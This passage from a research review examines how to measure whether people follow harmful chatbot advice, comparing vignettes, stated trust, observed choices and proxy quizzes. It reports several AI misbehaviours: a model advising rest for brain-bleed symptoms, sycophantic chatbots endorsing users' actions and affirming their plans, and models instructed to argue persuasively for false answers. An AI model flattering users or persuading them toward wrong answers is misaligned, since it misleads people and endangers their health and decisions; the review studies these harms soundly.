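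Participants rated whether the patient should take the advice, from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). The human nurse's advice averaged 3.36, the AI nurse's 3.20 and ChatGPT's 3.22. The gap between human and machine was statistically significant but small, and describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't raise its ratings. Whether the advice was intuitive mattered more. Intuitive advice averaged 3.40 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. This difference was 0.16 in the egg story and 0.41 in the chest story, so people were choosier about the content of advice when more was at stake, though not noticeably choosier about its source.

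The outcome is a judgement about someone else. Landrum and colleagues also point out that they did not test clearly incorrect advice. "High risk" describes the patient's condition, and going to an emergency room with chest pain is safe advice. The reflux advice is closest to this report's subject, because to a lay reader it looks like a potentially fatal mistake. Judging from the published averages, it scored about 3.0, still well on the "yes" side of the scale. But the advice was correct in context, and a careful reader might have seen that. Each level of risk also had only one story, so differences between the levels may partly reflect the topics, such as eggs or chest pain. The study also removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so the remaining participants were more attentive than people who skim chatbot answers at home.

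In both studies, participants read an answer someone else had obtained. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by letting participants talk to a live model. They gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten medical stories each. After three small pilot studies, they had changed the stories from the third person to the second ("You have a persistent headache..."). Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Everyone then chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and three doctors had already agreed on the right one for each story.

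Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, with no detectable difference between those who had a chatbot and those who didn't. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models chose correctly 56% of the time when the researchers gave them the full stories directly.

Useful information often got lost in both directions between participants and models. The models' responses included a relevant medical condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants who used the models named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers. Participants also left important symptoms out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Two participants described symptoms of a type of brain bleed in very similar words, but the model's response advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

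The dark-room answer is dangerous advice, and the model gave it without anyone planting it. Participants in this study chose what to do as if they were the patient, which is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating. But the main figures compare their choices with the doctors' answer, not with the model's recommendation, so they don't show how often people followed wrong advice. Someone who chose self-care would be counted as wrong whether they had followed the dark-room answer or ignored a model that urged them to seek care. The models also date from 2024, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models, though people's habit of leaving out symptoms has probably changed less.

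Using a language model to play the participants might save money, but the simulated scores only weakly predicted real people's when Bean and colleagues tried it with the same stories. The simulated patients chose correctly 57% of the time, and they varied much less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and story, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

### Nurses, electric shocks and mice

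To test whether vignettes predict behaviour, researchers need to compare what people say they would do with what people, ideally the same ones, do when given the chance. The best-known medical case is a 1966 experiment described in Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. Charles Hofling's team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. The caller said he was a doctor, though none of the nurses had met him, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

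Of the 22 nurses, 21 (95%) went to give the overdose. The team had also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse, so the vignette predicted that at most 6% would comply.

Those two numbers are not perfectly comparable, because the people who read the story were different people in a different hospital, and 21 of the 33 were students. Leaving out the students barely narrows the gap, though, since 10 of the 12 qualified nurses also said they would refuse. Several of Hofling's own investigators also did not expect many nurses to comply, according to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos.

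Interviews after the calls suggest that the gap arose partly because about half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. People reading a vignette don't have to spot the problem themselves, because they are told that "the maximum is 10 mg and the doctor orders 20." But this explains only part of the error. Even if every nurse who overlooked the label would have refused on seeing it, about half of the 22 would still have complied, far more than 6%. Those nurses had seen the dose and assumed that the doctor had a good reason for it.

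In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call, but they used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, ordered an overdose of a familiar drug (Valium) and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 (11%) prepared to give it. The study is usually described as a failure to replicate Hofling, but it also changes how one should see the vignette, because the 6% forecast was far too low for Hofling's hospital and quite close to Rank and Jacobson's result. Nurses who imagine a suspicious order may picture themselves knowing the drug and having someone to ask, and their prediction may be about right when those conditions hold. The samples are tiny, and because three conditions changed at once, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

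Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, produced an even larger gap. A researcher told participants to shock another man each time he answered a question wrongly, raising the voltage with each mistake. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Whenever participants hesitated, the researcher told them to go on, and 65% continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Milgram had described the procedure to 14 psychology students at Yale, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would go that far. Psychiatrists he consulted expected roughly one in a thousand.

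People still make this mistake, even though the experiment is now famous. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 online study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults predicted behaviour in Milgram's experiment. Participants expected much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them about Milgram's 65% obedience rate did not significantly change their predictions about themselves. These results support adding a third-person question when the story involves pressure, since people seem somewhat more realistic about others. They also suggest that telling participants to "be honest" is unlikely to help much.

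These forecasts were about orders, whereas a chatbot gives advice and can't reprimand anyone or stand beside them insisting that they continue. Their errors should therefore be larger than the error in a vignette about someone alone with a phone. The forecasts are more relevant when a person with authority passes on the machine's answer, as when a ward manager tells a nurse to use the dose the system recommends.

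Researchers have found similar gaps in moral choices where nobody gives an order. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn and colleagues let participants watch two cages and decide whether to press a button that would send an electric shock to one mouse instead of five. (No mouse received a shock.) People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to leave the button alone as people who faced it. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they actually pressed the button.

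Describing the situation in more detail may partly solve this problem. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let participants keep money if they allowed another person to receive painful shocks. Participants were far more generous in hypothetical choices than in real ones, but the gap narrowed as the researchers added detail about the situation. A one-sentence vignette about a chatbot recommending a dose leaves participants to imagine the rest, and they may imagine themselves as calmer and more careful than they would be.

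### When vignettes recover effects

All the evidence so far concerns levels. Testing effects requires many real decisions that differ in known ways, and Swiss citizenship votes meet that requirement. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's characteristics, including age, sex, origin and education, which made the ballot close to a real-life vignette study.

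In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and compared their answers with the old votes (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015). In the real ballots, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had faced 15 to 19 percentage points more rejection than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey design reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Across 21 effects, its average error was 2 percentage points and its largest was 9. But it badly underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting 21% for the real applicants when voters had rejected 37%, so respondents looked more welcoming than the voters had been.

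The best design showed two applicants side by side in a table. The design that looked most like the official leaflets, with one applicant described in a paragraph, did worst in the representative sample and showed no significant penalty for any origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents put less effort into it. In the single-paragraph version, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the side-by-side table. Some of those who accepted everyone may have meant it, but many were probably clicking through without much thought.

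A little algebra shows what such clicking does. Suppose a share *s* of participants say yes whatever the story, and the rest answer as they would really behave. If the real share who follow the advice is *p*, then

measured share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

Suppose 30% of people would really follow the advice from a nurse and 10% would follow it from a chatbot, but 40% of participants aren't paying attention and always click yes. The study would find 58% and 46%. Both levels are far too high, and the difference between them has shrunk from 20 points to 12. If the inattentive 40% always clicked no instead, the study would find 18% and 6%, which are too low but again 12 points apart. Inattention therefore makes effects look smaller whichever button people favour, while whether the levels are too high or too low depends on the button.

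The main AI studies described above each showed one story or answer at a time, much like the weakest Swiss design, so they may have understated the effects of source and accuracy. Using pairs would have a drawback, though, because a reader who sees a safe dose next to a harmful one has a good chance of spotting the harmful one, while a chatbot user normally sees only one answer. Paired stories seem better suited to comparing warnings or sources than to testing whether people notice an error.

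The choice of participants also made a large difference in Switzerland. When Hainmueller and colleagues repeated one of the paired designs with students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average error rose from 4 points to 7, and the largest error reached 28 points. A study of chatbot advice should therefore recruit people who actually ask chatbots about the problem in the story.

### When they miss the effects too

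The Swiss result is encouraging, but a later German test had the opposite result. Forster and Neugebauer sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants received an invitation. Eight weeks later they emailed the same employers a survey about nearly identical applicants, this time saying that the applicants were invented. Of these employers, 480 completed the survey.

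Employers invited similar shares of applicants in real life (54%) and in the survey (59%), though the match is partly accidental because the survey included some less qualified applicants. The effects of applicants' characteristics did not match. When employers believed the applications were genuine, they were 7 points less likely to invite applicants with Turkish names than those with German names, but this difference disappeared in the survey. Having started college and dropped out made no clear difference in real life (a statistically insignificant gain of 3 points) but reduced applicants' chances of an invitation by 5 points in the survey.

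Employers may have hidden their prejudice in the survey, since rejecting someone for a Turkish name is illegal. That could explain the missing penalty, but not the error about college, which is a respectable thing to consider. Looking only at employers with little tendency to give flattering answers did not bring the survey closer to reality, and neither did looking only at those who took more time over it. The second result is a problem for the Swiss explanation, because if lack of effort were the only cause, the slower employers should have done better.

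The two studies are not enough to establish how far vignettes can be trusted in general. The German study has the better match between participants, while the Swiss study compared many more effects. Together they suggest that a vignette about chatbot warnings could rank the warnings correctly, but that researchers shouldn't assume it does without checking at least one of the effects against behaviour.

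Kmetty and Stefkovics compared what each person said with what that person later did, instead of comparing averages. Nine months after the Hungarian survey, researchers invited the same people to a real data-donation project, and 769 of them were eligible. Their average stated willingness had been 5.1 out of 10, but while 62% signed the consent form, only 21% finished handing over their data. What people had said was moderately related to how far they got (a correlation ratio of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect link). Attitudes were more closely related to what people said, and demographic characteristics to what they did. Many willing people dropped out when they had to download and upload files, a laborious step that a vignette describes in a few words. The next section covers this gap between intention and behaviour.

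### Which way the error goes

People reading a vignette don't feel the fear they would feel in the real situation. This doesn't bias the estimated difference between two versions of the story if fear would change how many people follow the advice by the same amount in both. But if frightened people skip a warning that calm participants read, the vignette will overstate how useful the warning is.

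Vignettes are least suitable for studying the pressure itself. Compliance was 95% in Hofling's hospital study and 11% in Rank and Jacobson's, a difference of 84 points. A researcher using questionnaires would have started from a forecast of 6% in Hofling's conditions, so the safer conditions could have lowered the figure by 6 points at most. The researcher might have concluded that familiar drugs and helpful colleagues hardly matter. When authority or urgency drives people to follow dangerous advice, vignettes are therefore likely to underestimate both how many people follow it and how much removing the pressure would reduce that number.

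Other omissions raise the estimate. A participant can "take" eight tablets with one click, without finding the packet, reading it or being interrupted by a spouse. Many of the Hungarian volunteers who agreed to export their Facebook archive did not finish. Swallowing a pill is much easier than that, so the overestimate should be small for a wrong dose and larger for advice that takes days to follow, such as a dangerous fast.

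For a person alone with a chatbot, the two kinds of error may partly cancel out, but no study described here shows which is larger. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lacked the fear and urgency of real illness, as do Landrum and colleagues. Someone in severe pain may take an unsafe dose that they would have refused when paid £2.25 to read a story about it.

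## Stated and revealed reliance

Readers of a vignette have to imagine both the advice and their reaction to it. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving participants real advice about something harmless and asking what they think of it. The answers show stated reliance, which is how much people say they trust an adviser or intend to follow the advice. Revealed reliance is how far people's observed choices move towards the advice, and researchers measure it with the weight of advice or the switch rate.

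Stated reliance can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore back to take eight more painkillers. That person might say:

- "This chatbot is trustworthy," which expresses trust in the adviser.
- "That was a good answer," which expresses approval of the advice.
- "I'm going to take the tablets," which expresses an intention to follow it.

Someone could sincerely say that they trust a chatbot, approve of its answer, and intend to take the tablets it suggests, and still not take them. Only the statement of intention is about taking the tablets. The person might trust the chatbot because it is usually right and approve of the answer because it was clear and sympathetic, but then find that they have no tablets left.

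### Why people's statements and choices differ

Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the adviser in general. For example, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used a standard scale on which people rate whether an AI model is capable, consistent and truthful, among other qualities. Someone who has often used a chatbot for recipes and emails may rate it highly on all of these, but whether they take eight tablets on its advice depends on what they think of that particular answer.

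People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Few people want to tell a researcher that they would let a chatbot choose their medicine. Economists who prefer to study choices argue that people can state any preference without consequences. Observed choices are less prone to social desirability bias, but participants may still choose what makes them look good, since they usually know that researchers will see their choices.

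Even people who try to answer honestly may not know themselves well. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* reports no correlation between how much participants said they sought out thrills and how much they did so when facing heights in virtual reality.

Convenience also affects whether people follow advice. Someone who doubts the dose a chatbot recommends may take it anyway because the alternative is to wait on hold for a pharmacist. This may partly explain why participants in the screen-lock experiment did what the chatbot said even though they distrusted it. People may also fail to follow advice they trust if it is inconvenient, such as advice to keep a food diary for a month.

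Because these causes push in different directions, researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from what people say.

### Trust in a chatbot and a £97 lottery

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured stated reliance and real choices in the same people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to follow the winner's decision, so generosity could cost participants real money.

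The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, discuss it with another participant, or decide alone. Participants with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the chat and made their final decision afterwards. After exclusions, 572 people remained, of whom 423 made donation decisions and the rest served as the human advisers.

| | Chatbot | Another person | No adviser |
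|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Trustworthiness of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| "How convincing was the advice?" | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| "How much did the advice change your mind?" | 2.92 | 2.43 | – |

Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, with average ratings 0.92 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.92). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person with a chatbot gave a higher trust rating than about 82% of people with a human adviser. But none of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

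A researcher with only the trust ratings might have concluded that the chatbot had much more influence. The difference was much smaller when people were asked about changing their minds (*d* = 0.27), probably because that question was about the decision rather than the adviser. Among people with a chatbot, trust correlated only weakly with how much they said the advice had changed their minds (*r* = 0.17).

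However, the experiment does not show that trust has no effect on following, because both kinds of adviser gave nearly the same advice. The sums they suggested averaged £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the human advisers. If people planned to give £27 on average and every adviser suggested £36, people who moved 60% of the way towards a chatbot's suggestion would give £32.40, and people who moved 30% of the way towards a person's would give £29.70. The chatbot would have twice as much influence, but the averages would differ by only £2.70. The comparison of averages could easily have missed a difference that small, because its standard error was about £2.75. Maier and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test that took people's provisional amounts into account, and again found no difference. But the advisers suggested a sum in only 142 of the 294 conversations, so many participants had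 no figure to follow.

The chatbot also affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. If someone plans to give £20 and the chatbot approves, a £20 donation doesn't show whether they relied on its advice. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it apparently suggested less in the chats because it was adapting to the users. A much better test of trust's effect on whether people follow advice would have both kinds of adviser suggest £90 to people who planned to give £20.

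The comparison between the chatbot and no adviser is also imprecise. People with a chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more, so the chatbot could have reduced donations by a third or had no effect.

### The advisers people prefer and the advice they use

Forecasting experiments allow a better test of whether preferences matter, because researchers can measure how much people revise a numerical estimate. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events with advice from different sources. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two on both subjects.

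These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Whether people revised a forecast depended mostly on how far the advice was from their own estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them. A related paper, *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), reports that people revised their forecasts only about half the time, whatever the source of the advice, although following it would have improved their accuracy on average.

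*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments that tested whether preferences matter more when people can choose their adviser. Participants picked an adviser before seeing any advice. They tended to pick the human–algorithm hybrid when it was available, as their stated preferences would suggest, but the source they picked made no difference to how they revised their forecasts.

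This distinction matters for estimating harm because the number of people who follow a chatbot's dangerous advice depends on how many ask the chatbot and how many of those follow its answer. A survey of preferences may help predict how many people will ask a chatbot instead of a nurse, but in these forecasting studies it would not have helped predict what participants did with the answer.

Studies of preference and studies of advice-taking may lead to opposite conclusions. In some earlier experiments, people preferred algorithms to human judgment until they learned how the forecasts had turned out, and then preferred human judgment. Other experiments found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that the first group of researchers asked about preferences while the second measured advice-taking, which could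 explain the conflict.

Revealed reliance also depends on how it is calculated. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the pooled regression estimate of the weight on advice is 0.55 for both a human expert and a personal AI. The ordinary weight of advice, averaged over participants in the same part of the experiment, is 0.44 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI. Neither method shows a clear preference between the two advisers, but the regression estimates are more than 0.10 higher.

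### Flattering chatbots and intentions to apologise

Some studies that seem to be about behaviour mostly measure statements. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026) studied chatbots that flatter people by endorsing whatever they did. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In a third, 800 people talked to GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

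| Outcome | Type of measure | Result with flattering answers, compared with critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | Belief | 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined disputes, 1.04 in the real ones |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Intention | 1.45 and 1.03 points lower in the imagined disputes, 0.49 in the real ones |
| Using the model again for similar questions | Intention | Higher |
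| Quality of the answer | Approval | Higher |
| Trust in the model | Trust | Higher |
| Apologising or admitting fault in a letter | Behaviour in an imagined dispute | 50%, compared with 75% |

The points are on scales from 1 to 7, so the main results about repairing relationships and returning to the chatbot are intentions. The repair scale included statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", but someone may agree with that and never apologise. A Stanford news article, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, describes the finding carefully, saying participants "reported they were less likely to apologize".

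The letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute are the study's closest measure of behaviour. Those who had read a flattering answer apologised or admitted fault less often. But the analysis was exploratory, and the letters put no real friendships at stake.

The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was about a third as large in the real disputes as in the first experiment with imagined ones. This could mean that people are harder to influence about their own lives, but the imagined disputes were also ones in which most people would blame the participant, whereas the researchers chose more ambiguous situations for the real ones. None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing.

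The second experiment also showed that people's trust in advice does not always predict how much it changes their intentions. Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same answers but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the AI less, but flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by about as much in both groups. A label that makes people more sceptical of a chatbot may therefore do little to protect them from its advice.

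### How much behaviour changes when intentions change

Intentions are more useful if researchers know how much behaviour changes when intentions change. A correlation between the two isn't enough to show this. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that even if a variable predicts behaviour well, that doesn't establish how much behaviour would change if the variable changed.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change people's intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared the groups' later behaviour. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average but behaviour by only 0.36.

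For dangerous advice, this difference could lead a developer to overestimate how well a warning works. Suppose 12% of people would take a harmful dose suggested by a chatbot, and people's tendency to take it follows a bell curve. If a warning reduced that tendency by 0.66 standard deviations, only about 3% would take the dose. If it reduced the tendency by 0.36, about 6% would. A developer who assumed that behaviour would change as much as intentions would expect the warning to prevent almost three quarters of the poisonings, when it would prevent only about half.

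Researchers shouldn't multiply every effect on intentions by 0.36/0.66, though, because the relationship varied with the type of treatment and how researchers measured the outcomes. It may also depend on the act, since people who intend to exercise have to keep at it for weeks, while those who intend to take a tablet can do it in seconds. A later section covers how well people's intentions predicted whether they followed a chatbot's personal advice weeks later.

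### The case for self-reports

Research on risk-taking has found that behavioural tasks can be worse than questionnaires at measuring differences between people, so researchers should not always prefer observed choices to statements. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. These included questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and tasks such as pumping up a virtual balloon that earns more money until it bursts. They also asked how often people did risky things in real life, such as smoking, gambling and taking drugs.

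Six months later, 109 participants took the tests again. The average correlation between first and second scores was 0.68 for the questionnaires but only 0.46 for the behavioural tasks. Questionnaire scores also correlated more strongly with real risky activities, at 0.13 on average compared with 0.03 for the tasks. The tasks barely correlated with one another (0.08), so which people looked like risk-takers depended heavily on the task.

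The finding calls for caution because a correlation of 0.13 is small and people reported their own smoking and gambling. Those who like to appear careful may have given reassuring answers to both sets of questions. But similar findings exist outside risk-taking. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* cites a large preregistered study by Huang and colleagues in which behavioural measures of impulsivity were also less reliable than self-reports. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* covers French schools in low-income areas, where a questionnaire that teachers filled in had the highest correlation with students' behaviour and school results. Researchers studying advice could similarly ask a relative how the participant usually uses a chatbot.

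Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (2020), give two explanations. Many tasks are unreliable, and an unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything. The correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

With reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.56, but Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between the questionnaires and the tasks. Correcting for unreliability would raise this to only about 0.11, so the weak correlation must also have another cause.

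The other explanation is that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. Tasks usually encourage people to do their best, while questionnaires cover their typical behaviour. A participant who knows that a researcher is testing their judgement may read a chatbot's dose twice and spot the mistake. The same person at home, tired and in pain, may not read it carefully even once. Asking "How often do you check a dose before taking it?" might therefore predict their behaviour at home better than watching them check one in a laboratory.

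### Measures that separate conditions and measures that separate people

The evidence for behavioural tasks and the evidence against them are compatible, because a measure can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Researchers may want to compare conditions, such as whether fewer people take a harmful dose when the chatbot adds a warning, or to compare people, such as who is most likely to take it.

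Reliability, in the sense Dang and colleagues use, is about separating people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Variance between people comes from lasting differences, such as one person being more cautious than another, while error variance comes from things like a lucky guess or a noisy room. Large lasting differences help researchers tell people apart but make it harder to compare conditions, because any variation within a group makes a difference between groups harder to see.

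For instance, in two hypothetical tasks, A and B, people choose a dose of a made-up medicine after getting a chatbot's advice. A warning lowers the average dose by 20 mg in both tasks, but doses vary more from person to person in task B.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lasting differences between people | 20 mg | 80 mg |
| Standard deviation of random error | 40 mg | 40 mg |
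| Reliability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect of the warning (*d*) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Participants needed in each group | about 80 | about 310 |

(The last row is for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.) Task A needs about a quarter as many participants as Task B to test the warning, but it is nearly useless for finding out who takes large doses. Task B is the opposite. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox. A well-known example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. Nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" is in red ink, so the task shows the effect very consistently but doesn't distinguish well between people.

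A developer who wants to test a warning should randomly assign people to see it or not, then compare the two groups' choices. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average of a large group, so low reliability is not a serious problem here. But a bias that people share, such as exaggerating their caution, doesn't shrink as the group grows.

Finding out which people are most at risk requires a reliable measure, such as a good questionnaire or a task with many trials. Repeating a task helps because each person's errors tend to cancel out. If one question has a reliability of 0.2, the average of ten similar questions has a reliability of about 0.71. Repetition is easy with questions about the distance between cities but hard with dangerous advice. Participants who notice that one recommended dose is harmful are likely to be suspicious of the next nine, so many experiments can use only one or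 two dangerous answers per person. Such an experiment can estimate the share of people who follow the advice, but it can't reliably classify a particular person as gullible or careful.

Tasks can also track changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly took a short test of self-control in daily life. Changes in a person's performance predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, although people with better scores overall did not snack less. Researchers could use a similar design to test whether the same person checks a chatbot's answers less carefully when tired or in pain.

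People may answer a questionnaire consistently and still describe themselves inaccurately. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people rated how well they keep track of their own thinking. The questionnaire was internally consistent (0.86 out of 1), but people who rated themselves highly tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a set of reasoning puzzles. Someone who wrongly believes that they always check a chatbot's answers will probably say so again in six months.

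A study can produce reliable results and a large effect but still overestimate how often people would follow dangerous advice, because participants may be consistently more willing to take a dose they know is imaginary than a real one.

Statements are worth collecting even when researchers can observe choices, because they help explain why people chose as they did. If people take a wrong dose because they trust the chatbot too much, showing them its error rate might help. If they distrust it but have no easy way to check the dose, a link to a pharmacist would probably help more.

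## Proxy tasks: harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

A proxy task is a harmless task that researchers use in place of a dangerous one because they think it calls on the same judgement. For example, they might ask people a hard quiz question, have a chatbot give a wrong answer and count how many people adopt it. This lets researchers observe whether people follow bad advice instead of asking them whether they would, and the worst result for participants is a wrong answer.

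Five features determine how closely a proxy task resembles the dangerous case. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sore back to take eight more painkillers:

- The stakes are high, because the tablets could destroy the person's liver. A wrong quiz answer costs nothing, or a few cents.
- The act may be irreversible. Someone who has absorbed an overdose can't choose again, while a quiz just moves on to the next question.
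- Pain puts the person under time pressure.
- The person may have prior knowledge, for instance from taking the same drug for years.
- The person has some chance of noticing that the advice is wrong, because the packet gives the daily limit.

Leaving out a feature of the dangerous task can bias the result in either direction. People are probably less careful when nothing is at stake, which raises the share who follow wrong advice, but without time pressure they can check the advice, which lowers that share.

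### Quizzes with wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Those with the chat used it on about half of the puzzles. When they used it and the model was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

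It would be a mistake to conclude that the model misled people four times in five. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants who worked alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A fairer measure is how many right answers the wrong advice destroyed:

share of right answers lost = (accuracy without AI − accuracy with wrong AI) / accuracy without AI

People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI and 31.5% when they could consult a model that was wrong, a relative drop of 31%. But they consulted the model on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If the chat window made no difference when people ignored it, and if those who used it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the relative drop when they consulted it was about 59%. That is a large drop, especially for puzzles that most adults could check with simple arithmetic.

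Access to the chatbot also made people more confident (77% on average, compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Wrong advice still reduced accuracy in the other two experiments, in which Shaw and Nave either added time pressure or paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were correct.

People have a good chance of noticing when AI advice about a puzzle is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people little chance of noticing by asking about details of films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each received six questions and could always decline to answer.

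This quiz is more relevant to dangerous advice than most because it lets people decline to answer, just as someone who doesn't know whether a mushroom is safe can choose not to eat it. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

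Three of the experiments tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The reported accuracies imply these shares of right answers lost:

| How participants got the advice | No money at stake | 10 cents per question |
|---|---|---|
| On request, with the payment rule explained once | 64% | 48% |
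| On request, with a reminder at every question | 61% | 41% |
| Automatically, with a reminder at every question | 74% | 48% |

So even 10 cents protected a noticeable share of right answers. When people had to request the advice, they asked for it 9% to 14% less often if money was at stake. But even with reminders and money, people who could ask the model still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who couldn't.

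Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. They acknowledge that larger stakes or a risk to people's reputations might have closed more of the gap.

People who know nothing about a subject have little reason to resist advice about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. In each of its four experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. The fifth conversation was the test. In the four conversations before it,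 the adviser was always right in some groups and always wrong in others.

In the second experiment, the test used a question on which the student had very little confidence (23% on average). Nobody told students whether their answers were right, and about 89% switched to the model's answer, whether it had been right or wrong in the earlier conversations. In the third experiment, the test used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Every switch was therefore from a right answer to a wrong one:

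| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, students learned the right answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, students did not learn them | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students apparently didn't learn to distrust a model that was always wrong, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. They learned quickly when they were given feedback.

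Irreversibility matters most in its effect on feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know, and that the results of advice about money or diet may arrive late or have several possible causes. With a poisonous dose, the first clear feedback may be the poisoning itself. Results from tasks without feedback are therefore a better guide than results from tasks with it to how a person would respond to their first dangerous answer from a chatbot.

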